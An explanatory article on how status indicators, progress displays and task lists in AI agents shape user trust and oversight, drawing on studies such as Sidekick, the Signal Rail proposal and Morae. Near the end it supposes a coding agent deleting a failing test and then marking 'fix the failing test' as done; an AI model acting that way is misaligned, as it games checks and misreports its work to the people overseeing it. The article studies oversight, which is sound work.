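# Visual signals of confidence and progress in AI agents, and their effect on trust and oversight

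## What users of AI agents can see, and what trust and oversight mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as clicking, running code or sending messages. A computer-use agent is one that operates software much as a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or through a browser. Few people follow every action such an agent takes. They know about its work mostly from what the interface shows, such as an icon that marks the agent as running, a progress display, a plan, a statement of confidence, a record of past steps or a message at the end. These visual signals can change how much people trust the agent and how often they catch its mistakes, but one can change without the other.

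### One task, from request to result

Suppose a user asks a computer-use agent to buy two museum tickets for Saturday afternoon, one at the student price. In ChatGPT, the agent works in a "cloud browser", which runs on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT by default asks permission to open the museum's website. If the site requires an account, the agent pauses and shows the user a sign-in form, with the web address and a preview to check. Progress appears in the conversation. The user can close their computer, and the task continues until it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. ChatGPT asks for confirmation in the chat before paying. OpenAI advises users to check the final result before relying on it.

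The Chrome browser has a similar feature, auto browse, with different signals. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a plan that the user reviews before clicking "Start Task", an icon on the tab where the agent is working, and a notification at the top of the browser when the user has to do something. When the feature launched in January 2026, 9to5Google (2026) also described a glow around the tab and a side panel listing each step. Users had to press the buy button themselves.

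How much a person sees can depend on a setting. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode, in which Claude asks for approval before acting, and an automatic mode, in which Claude reviews its own actions for safety and interrupts the user only when needed. Automatic mode is the default in the newer of the extension's two side panels. Manual mode begins with a plan for the user to approve only in the older panel. Claude is not allowed to make purchases in any mode, so the user would have to finish the ticket order themselves.

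If the agent picks Sunday instead of Saturday, the tab still glows, the steps scroll past and the request for confirmation arrives. The only visible difference is one word in a list of steps or a line of the order, which the user will miss unless they are looking at it.

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine computer-use agents and sorted what their interfaces show into types, including the agent's actions, reasoning, plan and current status. They then had 20 employees of a large technology company give tasks to a web agent that was actually a researcher in another room. In one task, the "agent" ran normally but selected the wrong option. Participants wanted the agent's actions to be visible on the screen at all times, but generally agreed that they would be unlikely to watch closely in real use because doing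 so would use up the time the agent was supposed to save. Several pointed out that they could then easily miss errors. For the times when they were not watching, participants asked to see the agent's progress, the duration, and whether each step had succeeded.

Users can find some of what they would otherwise miss in the action history, the record of steps, explanations and screenshots that an agent shows them (papers often call it a trace). One participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues explained that someone who watches the agent scroll through a list of holiday rentals knows that "it's only looked at these six", which a final recommendation alone would not show.

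### Trust, reliance and oversight

Trust is a person's attitude towards the agent, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting the agent's result or leaving it unchecked. Overreliance means accepting the agent's work when it is wrong.

Oversight means watching or reviewing an agent's work to notice errors and correct or stop them. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists four things that effective oversight depends on: access to the relevant facts, power to affect what happens, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Visual signals mainly provide access to the facts. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* gives an example of a user lacking the power to act. The cloud browser sometimes displayed a clear request for the reviewer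 to take over, but the reviewer could not, because the interface had frozen or the login panel did not appear.

The table shows the four things that can happen when an agent delivers a result and a user decides what to do with it.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is right** | Time saved | Good work wasted |
| **Agent is wrong** | Overreliance: the error goes through | Successful oversight: the user catches the error |

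More trust tends to move people from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, which is a gain in the top row and a loss in the bottom row.

In a hypothetical case, an agent places 100 ticket orders, 10 of them wrong. A user checks 60 at random and spots every error among them, so on average the user catches six wrong orders and misses four. The designers then add a friendlier display. The user trusts the agent more and checks only 20 orders, which on average catches two errors and misses eight. Trust ratings have risen and the share of accepted orders has gone from 94% to 98%, so a company that tracked only those two measures would count the new display as a success, even though oversight has become much worse.

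If the same user has a display that marks 20 orders as doubtful, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones, checking those 20 takes no more effort than before and catches 8 errors instead of 2. The display helps because it separates the rows of the table, and trust as such plays no part.

### When people trust an AI and check it anyway

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), a study from Milan, suggests that trust does not translate directly into reliance, so a questionnaire about trust is not enough to predict overreliance. Fifty-six people, most of them computer science students, each watched seven short videos. After each video, they answered a question about the order of events and then inspected an answer that supposedly came from an AI. For some groups this was actually the correct reference answer,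 and some later participants saw deliberate errors. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose a policy for a similar task in future: reject the AI's help, use it but verify the output independently, or delegate fully.

Over the 392 trials, participants chose verification 230 times, rejection 114 times and full delegation 48 times. They gave a trust rating of 3 or 4 in 217 trials, but still chose to verify or reject in 172 of those (79.3%). Even at the highest rating, they chose verification in 37 of 64 trials. They chose full delegation with a rating of 2 or less three times.

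Trust still mattered a good deal. When a person's trust rating was one point above their own average, the odds that they chose a stronger form of delegation were about fifteen times higher. Those odds also rose by roughly 22% with each successive task, while trust showed no matching upward trend, so something besides trust also affected delegation. Chiatti and colleagues cannot tell whether growing familiarity or fatigue caused the rise. The half of participants who also saw an editable diagram of the people, objects and actions in the video were more willing to delegate, though the estimate is very imprecise. Their delegation matched their trust no more closely than that of the other participants.

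The 79.3% figure probably overstates how vigilant people are, because participants only stated what they would do on a future task, and choosing "verify" took no effort. Records of real conversations suggest that people check less. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of them, the user visibly asked for support or disputed the answer. This figure is biased in the opposite direction, because chat records don't show when users look something up elsewhere. The tasks and people also differ between the two sources, so the gap between the figures does not measure how much less people check than they say they will. It is still a reason to prefer studies that record what people do.

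### Why supervisors of reliable machines stop looking

The worry that people will not watch a machine that nearly always works is much older than AI agents. The classic statement of it is "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave that same operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

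People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited laboratory research showing that even a highly motivated person can keep watching a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. If an alarm does the watching, somebody still has to notice when the alarm stops working. Taking over is also hard, because the operator has had little recent practice and has not been following the process closely enough to know its present state. And if the designers installed the automation because it decides faster or better than a person, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

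Later researchers called the resulting lapse of attention complacency. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had participants steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. Participants overlooked most of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but caught most of them when its reliability kept changing. They did well in either case when watching the gauges was their only task.

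Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this line of work in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. They linked it to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. This bias can lead to errors of omission, where the user does nothing because the system raised no warning, or errors of commission, where the user acts on its wrong advice.

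Consumer products now present it as a feature that users can turn their attention to other tasks while an agent works. Chrome users can keep browsing other sites, and ChatGPT users can switch off their device. These users have one advantage over Bainbridge's operators, because an agent that keeps an action history lets them review its work later, when it suits them, instead of watching it live. But reviewing also takes attention, and people have little reason to review closely after a long run of correct results.

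A more reliable agent can still be the better choice when people stop checking its work. In the ticket example, an agent that made one error in 100 orders, with nobody checking, would let fewer errors through than the agent that made ten errors and had a careful user. The lack of checking is a problem in tasks where a single error can do serious harm, because nobody is likely to catch it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias. It covers "high-risk" systems, chiefly those for listed uses such as recruitment and those built into regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems, including their interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and "remain aware" of automation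 bias. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, delayed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that buys museum tickets would probably fall outside the article, and Langer and colleagues note that the Act does not require private end-users to carry out oversight. Even where the article applies, awareness may be a weak remedy for the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

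### What an agent's display can convey

Design raises the matter of what to show. A widely used answer is the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014 for people who supervise robots and other autonomous systems. It builds on the work of the engineer Mica Endsley, who described situation awareness as perceiving what is around one, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The model sets out three matching levels of information about an agent:

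- **Level 1** covers what the agent is doing: its current goal, status, plan and actions. *It is selecting two tickets for Saturday at 14:00.*
- **Level 2** covers why: its reasoning, and the constraints it has taken into account. *The earlier afternoon slots have sold out.*
- **Level 3** covers what it expects to happen, and how surely. *The total should come to €27, but the museum may not accept this student card.*

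The purpose is to match the user's trust to the agent's actual abilities, which sometimes means lowering that trust. Most of the signals in the ticket example belong to level 1, since the glow, the tab icon, the list of steps and the plan all concern what the agent is doing now. Level 3 would often be the most useful to a buyer with thirty seconds to spare, because it directs them to the student card. It is also the hardest to supply, because the agent must estimate its own chance of success. That estimate helps only if it is well calibrated, so that about 80% of the tasks the agent marks at 80% succeed. Researchers have since tested the levels in experiments, largely with agents that propose plans to an operator.

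The model sorts information by content but does not show whether a person takes it in or whether it is correct. Any signal has to pass three tests to establish that.

An icon on a browser tab doesn't help a user who is reading another page or has left the room. Researchers can test whether users notice a signal by tracking their eyes or by asking them afterwards what was on the screen.

Users can see a signal and still misunderstand it. For example, a user may take "Task complete" to mean that the museum has issued the tickets when the agent has only filled in the form. A study therefore has to ask users what they think a signal means.

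Testing whether a display is true requires no human participants. It means comparing the display with what happened, in this case by checking whether the museum has the order for the right day and at the right price. Users often can't easily make this comparison themselves. In the chatbot exchanges that Biswas and Lin analysed, 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address that the user could open.

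A signal can pass any of these tests and fail the others, and some failures do more harm than others. If nobody notices a correct warning, the user is no worse off than with no warning. But a green tick on a failed purchase is a silent failure, in which nothing on the screen shows that the task went wrong. The more clearly the user sees and understands the tick, the less reason they have to check the order.

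## Status indicators: showing whether an agent is working, waiting or stuck

A status indicator shows an agent's present state, such as working, waiting for the user or stopped by an error. People who have switched to another task need it to decide whether to come back, and if it is poor they check on the agent themselves. Before building an experimental status display, Chang, Xu and colleagues (*Sidekick*, 2026) questioned 15 users of generative AI tools and three experts in computer-use agents. Twelve of them described moving to other tasks while a long job ran. The tools gave few signs of how the job was going, so several kept switching windows to look. One checked constantly "because I don't want to lose my flow".

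### Six states and one spinner

A useful indicator distinguishes at least six states, because the user needs to respond differently to each. The table illustrates them with the museum tickets example.

| State | What is happening | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The agent is choosing a date | Nothing |
| Waiting on something else | The museum's site is slow to load | Nothing yet |
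| Needing the user | A sign-in form is open | Act now, or the task stands still |
| Finished | The agent has ended its run | Check the order |
| Failed | The site has rejected the card | Retry or take over |
| Interrupted | The user pressed stop halfway through | Find out what the agent left half done |

A spinner, the small turning circle or flickering character that most software uses for "busy", covers the first two rows and sometimes the third. It shows only that something is running. A timer usually drives the animation and keeps going even when the work stalls, so the spinner looks the same whether an agent is making progress or has clicked the same unresponsive button thirty times.

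Better status indicators depend on what the program around the AI model can detect. On each pass through an agent's loop, the program sends the model the task and the latest view of the screen, the model returns an action, and the program carries it out. The program can therefore record exactly when it is waiting for the model, when a tool is running, when a request to the user is open, and when the user has pressed stop. It can also record when the model has ended the run, though not whether the task succeeded. But no event in the loop marks an agent as stuck. Someone or something has to judge whether it is, because clicking a dead button produces the same sequence of requests and actions as making progress.

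### The Signal Rail

Command-line agents, which run in the text window where programmers type commands, often track their state in more detail than they show at a glance. Grella (2026), in *The Signal Rail*, surveyed several of them in August 2026. OpenAI's Codex tool has five labels (STARTING, READY, WORKING, WAITING and THINKING), all shown with the same spinner. Google's Gemini tool also has a single spinner, which freezes while the tool waits for the user to confirm something, and it adds static icons in the window title. Two add-on monitors distinguish three or four states, mostly by colour. Users can tell what the tool is doing if they read the words, but if they only see the window from the corner of an eye or from across the room, they learn little more than whether it is busy.

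The Signal Rail is Grella's proposal for a one-row status line that people could, with a little practice, recognise without reading. The name of the state is on the left, a value such as the elapsed time or an error code can appear on the right, and the rail, a strip of character cells, runs between them. The strip has three zones in the order of the agent's work: input takes the left 28%, processing the middle 44%, and output or action the right 28% (7, 11 and 7 cells on a 25-cell strip). The zones have no visible borders, but they limit where activity may appear.

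Each of the twelve states has its own rule for movement. Some states concern listening and speaking because the design was originally intended for a voice assistant.

| State | Where | What the rail does |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Processing | Shows one marker and does not move |
| Listening | Input | A shape grows and shrinks with the sound level |
| Captured | Input | The shape collapses into a small block |
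| Thinking | Processing | A bright cell crosses a scattered pattern from left to right, then starts again |
| Speaking | Output | Short bursts set off from the zone's edge and travel right |
| Acting | Whole rail | A bar fills if the tool reports real progress; otherwise one small packet moves |
| Waiting | Where work stopped | Everything freezes except one pulsing marker |
| Needs input | Input and processing | Two markers alternate, leading left towards the user |
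| Complete | Whole rail | One sweep to the right, then a steady row |
| Warning | Whole rail | A fixed pattern pulses without moving |
| Error | Whole rail | The row lights up, goes dark and settles into a broken line |
| Interrupted | Back to the left | Movement stops and retracts, leaving a hard cut |

Movement to the right stands for processing or output, and the rail may suggest movement to the left only when the agent hands control back to the user or withdraws an operation. The thinking state may not bounce back and forth, because then neither direction would have a meaning. An inactive cell appears as a dash so that a blank can stand for a break in the line after an error.

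An agent can be in several of these states at once, but the rail can show only one. Grella ranks them from highest to lowest priority: error, interrupted, warning, needs input, waiting, the three kinds of ordinary work (acting, thinking, speaking), complete and idle. An error that occurs during a "complete" sweep can therefore replace it. A request for the user's input is shown ahead of any ongoing work, which is the right choice for people who look only occasionally.

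Further rules forbid the rail from showing information the system does not have. It may display a percentage only if the underlying tool reports one; a task of unknown length gets the moving packet without a number. It may not add decimal places that the data don't support, show activity when the microphone is silent, or animate an idle agent as if it were working. Grella allows one small exception. If a tool's reported progress slips back a little, the bar stays at its highest value, which can briefly overstate progress. In the working voice assistant that uses the rail, only a countdown timer gets a percentage. The assistant has no warning state because nothing in the software could truthfully trigger one. The rules rest on Grella's hypothesis that users who catch an interface inventing progress learn to distrust every other signal too. No experiment on the rail has yet tested this.

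The rules do not remove the spinner's main weakness. In the thinking state, the bright cell moves one place every sixth of a second, whether or not anything arrives from the model. If the model's server stopped responding and the program failed to notice, the cell would keep crossing the strip. The rail is accurate only when the software gives it the right state to draw. In the voice assistant, a request that the user leaves unanswered also fades to idle after about 15 seconds, which suits conversation better than long tasks. With the same timeout, someone who left a ticket-buying agent alone over lunch would come back to an idle rail, with no sign that the agent had needed them.

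Nobody has tested the rail with users, so it is unclear whether people can tell its twelve patterns apart. The patterns differ in design, and automated tests confirm that the software draws them consistently. Grella outlines a suitable experiment, which would compare the rail with a spinner, each with and without the written label, and measure how quickly and accurately people name the state at first sight and after some use.

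### How well people read lights and movement

Results from older devices suggest that users may misread visual patterns that signal status. Smart speakers have shown their state through coloured, moving lights for years, and Amazon's current guidance for the Echo lists twelve indicators. Kunchay and Abdullah (2021), in *Assessing Effectiveness and Interpretability of Light Behaviors in Smart Speakers*, surveyed 1,006 smart speaker users in seven countries, who on average identified 37% of the light behaviours correctly. Using the speakers had evidently not been enough to teach them what the lights meant.

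A single light can convey even less. Grella recounts a 2012 study in which Chris Harrison and colleagues designed 24 ways for one small light to blink or fade, hoping to express eleven states of a device. People sorted them into only five distinguishable categories, and none of the 24 worked well for states in which the device was unable to do something, which are among the ones a user most needs to recognise. In a survey about a light strip meant to announce a self-driving car's intentions, respondents read the direction of the moving light as the reverse of what the designers meant. These results support the rail's written label, which none of the older lights had, more than its movements.

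The best evidence that lights can work comes from CoBot, a wheeled robot that escorts visitors and carries objects around a university building. In *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights*, Baraka and Veloso (2018) fitted it with light strips and sorted its states into three classes: progressing through a task, blocked by an obstacle, and waiting for a person's help. When several states hold at once, a ranking decides which one the lights show, as on the Signal Rail. If CoBot meets an obstacle while escorting someone, it shows "blocked", and if it needs somebody to press a lift button, it shows "waiting", because the escort cannot continue until the obstacle is cleared or the button is pressed.

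Thirty-eight people with backgrounds in robotics, design or engineering chose a robot's light animations from a small catalogue. They preferred a slow blue pulse for waiting, a red flash for blocked, and a bar that climbs the robot's body for progress. The most popular colours for the bar were green on red, but in real deployments people took the red to mean "blocked", so Baraka and Veloso changed the background to a faint blue. Surveying people about each signal separately will miss this sort of clash.

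They then showed nine videos of the robot to 42 other people, half of whom saw it with its lights on, and asked what the robot was doing or why it had stopped, with four answers to choose from. Those who saw the lights were right 75.66% of the time, against 56.08% for the rest. The score isn't directly comparable with the 37% for smart speakers, because the videos also showed the robot's surroundings, and people scored 56% from those alone. The lights were also easier to interpret because viewers had only three animations to learn.

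The lights had a less clear effect on trust than on understanding. Viewers who saw them reported a larger gain in their trust in robots, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted CoBot or robots in general. They also did not differ significantly in their confidence in their answers, although the viewers who saw the lights were right much more often.

Baraka and Veloso also tested whether the light changed what people did. They parked the robot by a lift and displayed a request on its screen to press the button. When the blue light was pulsing, 17 of 30 passers-by helped (56.7%), compared with 7 of 30 (23.3%) when it was off. Most of that difference came from one of the three floors, where 7 of 10 people helped with the light on and 1 of 10 with it off, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show whether people understood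 the light as a request for help or simply looked up because of it and read the screen. A plain lamp with no designed meaning would have been a useful comparison. Either effect would be useful in an agent's "needs input" signal, provided that a readable message appears next to the light.

### Showing that an agent is stuck

Chang and colleagues built Sidekick, a display that tries to detect when an agent is stuck, a state that a program cannot simply look up. Sidekick sits on top of a computer-use agent, and the only action it can take is to pause the agent. After each of the agent's actions, a second AI model compares screenshots from before and after and judges whether the screen now matches what the agent was trying to do. Sidekick counts an error if nothing has changed or if the wrong thing has.

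The number of consecutive errors sets the colour of a small window that stays on top of whatever the user is doing. The window starts green and turns yellow after more than three errors, orange after more than six and red after more than eight, when Sidekick also pauses the agent. Chang and colleagues based these thresholds on error patterns they saw while developing the prototype. The window doesn't disturb the user when the agent makes one error and recovers, but the yellow warning comes late for users who want to know about such errors.

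The window also shows a one-sentence summary of the agent's latest activity and a thumbnail of its screen. When the user returns to the agent, Sidekick pauses it and plays a short review of what it did while the user was away, with narration timed to screenshots. Sidekick then marks earlier and more recent actions in different colours. While the user watches the agent live, Sidekick reads the agent's reasoning aloud and marks each click on the screen.

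Thirty people, with an average age of about 23, tried the system. They solved two-digit sums while an agent copied scores from a reference table into three spreadsheet columns of 16 entries each. The researchers had the agent make two random errors in each column. A correct entry earned three points and a wrong one lost twelve, so fixing an error was worth as much as solving fifteen sums. Participants worked in eight-minute sessions under four conditions: no agent, an agent with an ordinary chat window, an agent with an added text window that summarised its state but never changed colour, and Sidekick. The table gives the averages for the three conditions with an agent.

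| | Chat only | Chat and text window | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 148 | 139 | 163 |
| Spreadsheet score | 79 | 69 | 98 |
| Errors in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds of monitoring per switch | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

People working without an agent averaged 115 points. Sidekick significantly reduced the number of errors, to roughly half that with the chat window. Each error took fifteen points off the score, so this difference accounts for nearly all of the gap in spreadsheet scores. The evidence that Sidekick improved the total score over plain chat is weaker, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.079). Scores on the sums, the number of switches and the time spent monitoring did not differ significantly between the displays, so participants using Sidekick caught more errors without looking at the agent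 noticeably more.

Participants trusted the agent about equally under all three displays, and were about equally confident that they could complete both tasks accurately. But their ratings of how helpful the feedback was, and of how well they could notice errors in time, did change. The display made checking more effective without changing attitudes, much like the display that marks doubtful orders in the ticket example.

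The text window without colour changes gave users more information than the chat alone, yet their scores were no better, and the average was slightly lower. One participant felt that its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". Another found it impossible to do sums and read the text at the same time. Chang and colleagues suggest that the static colour may have created a false sense of security. The evidence for this is a few interview remarks, but it is plausible that users take an unchanging indicator to mean that nothing needs their attention.

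It is less clear which part of Sidekick helped. Twenty-one participants credited the colours. But the planted mistakes were single wrong numbers, two to a column, and under the published thresholds a single wrong entry would not obviously produce the four consecutive errors needed to turn the window yellow. The thumbnails, the spoken reviews or the pause on return may account for much of the benefit, and the experiment varied all these features together. It also measured how well people performed with the colours, but not how often the colours were right. The model behind them can misread a screenshot, and then the window stays green while an agent is failing or interrupts one that is working correctly.

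The result may depend on the heavy penalty. In pilot runs with smaller penalties, participants overlooked the agent's errors, so Chang and colleagues raised the penalty until people had a reason to look for them. Someone who has delegated a dull job at home may have less reason to check. A few participants also disliked the extra material, and one preferred the chat window for its simplicity and asked for a plain colour cue on demand.

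### How current products mark that an agent is in control

Commercial agents use simpler signs than either prototype, and many of these signs show where the agent is acting, not how well the work is going. Google's auto browse uses glowing tabs, while Claude's browser extension gathers the tabs it opens into a group with its own colour, which Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* says lets users tell them from their personal browsing. The side panel with the conversation stays visible. When programmers run browser tasks from the coding tool Claude Code, according to Anthropic, they can see the actions in a Chrome window in real time, and Claude pauses at a login page or CAPTCHA and asks the user to deal with it.

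A coloured tab group shows which pages the agent can act on, which matters for oversight, but it looks the same whether Claude is working, waiting or stuck. The extension signals changes of state through notifications and sounds, which can reach someone who is looking at another window. Anthropic lists notifications for when Claude has finished or needs the user to do something, but neither covers an agent that keeps trying without making progress. Users also have to switch the notifications on.

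Claude can control the whole desktop as well as the browser. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes a beta feature for macOS and Windows that lets Claude click, type and open apps on the user's own screen. According to the Claude Code documentation, the user's other visible apps disappear when Claude starts to control the screen, and only one session can control it at a time. If a second session tries, it fails with an error message that names the session in control. Anthropic notes that a session keeps control until it exits, even if its task is finished, so the message shows which session controls the screen but not whether it is still working.

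Hiding a person's other windows is a signal they can hardly miss, but it also stops them working. According to Android Authority's *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026), Claude can now work in the background while the user carries on, and waits for a break in their typing if it needs the keyboard. This is more convenient, but it leaves only notifications and small signs at the edge of the screen to show the agent's state. The people in Sidekick's experiment were in that position, and with only the chat window they left an average of two and a half errors in the spreadsheet.

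### Users who cannot see the cues

Almost all of these signals depend on sight, and many on colour. About one in twelve men of northern European descent has trouble telling some reds from greens, the two ends of Sidekick's scale. Sidekick's window has text beside the colour, but reading it takes the attention that the colour was supposed to save. Baraka and Veloso avoided a red-and-green bar partly for this reason, but they showed their videos only to people who weren't colour-blind, so their accuracy figures don't cover people who are.

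The Signal Rail does more for accessibility than the other designs. No two of its states differ by colour alone, and its specification requires separate versions for plain characters, reduced movement and no movement. Its warning pulse brightens twice every 1.4 seconds, within the general limit of three flashes a second in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. These measures help people who see the screen differently, but the rail is useless to anyone who uses a screen reader, software that turns the screen's text into speech or braille. As Grella acknowledges, a screen reader will either skip the constantly redrawn row or read out the names of its symbols. A separate text message, announced once each time the state changes, would fix this. Since 2018, the web guidelines have included a similar requirement that pages mark up status messages so that screen readers can announce them without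 moving the user away from what they are doing. Grella knows of no such specification for status displays in terminals.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, studied how the lack of such signals affects blind and low-vision users. Four participants used a browser agent for their everyday tasks for a week. They could read the interface's written log of steps, but it seldom showed accurately whether a step had worked, and several tasks looked complete when the agent had failed. The participants asked for sounds or short messages during the run and an explicit confirmation at the end.

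Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues then built, uses sounds to signal its status. It plays a clicking sound when it presses a button or link and a typing sound when it fills in a field. One tone means that it needs the user to make a choice, and another means that an action has succeeded. At least the clicking and typing sounds need little learning, because they resemble noises that computers already make. At the end, the user can ask a second AI model to check the result on the screen.

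Ten blind and low-vision people compared Morae with the open-source agent TaxyAI and with OpenAI's Operator, which ran in a remote browser and showed its work as a stream of pictures. They rated from 1 to 7 how aware they were of the agent's actions and of the results.

| | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of actions | 3.5 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Awareness of results | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

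The gap between sighted people and screen reader users is widest when they check results. A sighted person could look at Operator's stream and see whether a calendar entry had changed, but a screen reader had no access to the remote page. Participants therefore had to trust the agent's report, and one often felt unsure whether a requested change had taken effect.

These ratings measure how aware people felt, not whether they could tell a real success from a failure that came with a confirmation tone. A tone can be wrong as easily as a green window can. Unlike the other agents, Morae also stopped to ask about choices and described the options, which may explain part of the improvement. These extra steps made tasks take longer, about 129 seconds on average compared with 87 for Operator, but participants completed more tasks with Morae and preferred it. Some wanted to adjust the sounds, and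 one suggested vibration, which would also reach people who cannot hear them.

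## Progress displays: showing how far an agent has got

A progress display shows how much of an agent's task is done and how much remains, which helps users decide whether to wait or start something else. The familiar form is a bar that fills from left to right. It works well when the size of the job is known before the work starts, but this is rarely the case for an agent.

### What progress bars do for people

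Progress bars were still uncommon when Myers (1985) tested them on 48 people in *Percent-Done Progress Indicators to Enhance User Interfaces*. Each person used and rated two versions of a simplified transport management program. Those who compared a version with progress indicators to one without rated the version with indicators clearly better, and 86.1% of participants liked the indicators.

Myers thought progress bars were useful because they let people estimate when a job would finish and plan around it. The bars also showed whether the program had crashed, since they stopped moving if the program stopped updating them. A spinner that runs on a timer doesn't show this. Myers preferred a picture to a printed percentage partly because a picture suggests that the estimate is rough. However, the experiment measured how much people liked the indicators, not whether they planned their time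 better.

Later researchers changed the bar's movement to make the wait feel shorter. In *Rethinking the Progress Bar*, Harrison, Amento and colleagues (2007) showed 22 people pairs of 5.5-second bars and asked which felt faster. The bars moved in nine patterns, which included moving steadily, pausing at different points, speeding up and slowing down. The two that sped up towards the end felt faster than the steady bar. A pause near the end made the wait feel longer, while an early pause made little difference.

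One of the two winning bars was, by its formula, only 10% full halfway through the wait. Anyone who extrapolated from it then would have expected the whole wait to last five times as long as it did.

Harrison and colleagues advised against altering the progress bar for jobs with predictable progress, such as copying a file. They suggested altering it when the software can only guess how long the job will take, for example by holding back some early progress and showing it later to cover a stall. This makes the wait more pleasant for someone who has to watch the bar anyway, but it takes information away from someone deciding whether to leave, who already has the least information in jobs like these.

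Harrison, Yeo and Hudson's *Faster progress bars* (2010) tested the bar's appearance. Twenty people compared seven bars with moving stripes, according to *Studies breakdown and topic preparation* (2018), the notes of students who planned to replicate the study. Stripes that moved backwards and slowed down made the wait seem shortest. Feels Fast's *time perception illusions* reports that it seemed 11 to 12% shorter than with a plain bar. These bars and the 2007 ones ran for only about five seconds, so the results don't show whether the same effects hold over the minutes an agent may take.

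### Why an agent cannot compute a true percentage

A progress percentage is the work done divided by the total work. Both numbers are available when a computer copies a file. An agent discovers much of its task as it goes, so the total isn't available in advance. The agent may open a page and find an extra form, or try an approach that fails and have to go back.

Suppose the agent buying museum tickets plans five steps: open the museum's site, find a slot on Saturday afternoon, select two tickets, fill in the names, and pay. After four steps, the bar reads 80%. The site then asks for proof of student status, and the agent finds it needs five more steps: create an account, confirm the email address, sign in, upload a photo of the student card, and apply the discount. It has now done four of ten steps, so the true figure is 40%.

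Even that figure covers only the steps the agent knows about, and it counts them equally. If the first four steps took ten seconds each and the other six will take a minute each, the agent is 10% of the way through by time (40 seconds out of 400). A finished step can also become unfinished. If the basket expires while the user is looking for the student card, the agent has to select the tickets again.

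Predicting the time directly is also hard. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast an agent's run time by giving a language model the request and the early part of the run. The forecasts were not accurate enough to use. They tended to be too long, and their quality depended heavily on the model and platform. Pu and colleagues suspect that agents are harder to forecast than jobs such as compiling code because agents branch and backtrack. A company with records of thousands of similar ticket orders might still be able to give a typical range based on past orders, but the current order could fall far outside it.

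The table compares four ways to handle the jump from five steps to ten.

| Display | What the user sees | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Let the bar fall | 80% drops to 40% | Why it fell, and that it may fall again |
| Hold the bar | 80% until the agent has done eight of the ten steps | That the task has doubled in length |
| Show a step list | Four ticks and six open steps, five of them new | How long each step will take, and whether the ticked steps are right |
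| Show elapsed time only | "2 min 10 s" | How much remains, and whether the agent is getting anywhere |

Holding the bar in place is comfortable to watch but misleading. The Signal Rail allows it for small drops in progress, though it otherwise forbids invented progress. Here, the bar would overstate progress by 40 percentage points at first and stay still through the next four steps, just as it would if the agent were stuck.

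Letting the bar fall is more accurate but may put users off. In an online questionnaire experiment described in *The impact of progress indicators on task completion*, more people gave up when early feedback showed slow progress. Those people were doing the work themselves, so someone waiting for an agent might react less strongly. Leaving can also be sensible, as when a user sees the bar at 40% and does something else for ten minutes while the agent works.

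A step list with the elapsed time beside it probably loses the least information. Users can see which steps were added and so why the task is delayed, and the software doesn't have to invent a total. But a list takes longer to read than a bar, which matters to people who only glance at it.

### Task lists in coding agents

Coding agents already use step lists. *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)* (Yocco, 2026) gives the example of Devin, which shows a checklist of finished and remaining tasks. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had similar lists in 2025. In both, the model writes the list, marks each item as pending, in progress or completed, and can revise the list as it works.

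This makes the list flexible, but it also means a tick records only the model's own judgement. If an agent deletes a failing test and then ticks "fix the failing test", the list looks the same as it would after a real repair. A tick can be false, just as the agent's report at the end of a task can be.

Yocco prefers checklists to progress bars for tasks of unpredictable length, because users should be more patient if they can see which step is taking a long time. This is a designer's judgement and isn't based on an experiment. A checklist can also show partial success, such as a booked flight and hotel next to a failed car rental, whereas a single error message would lead users to think everything had failed.

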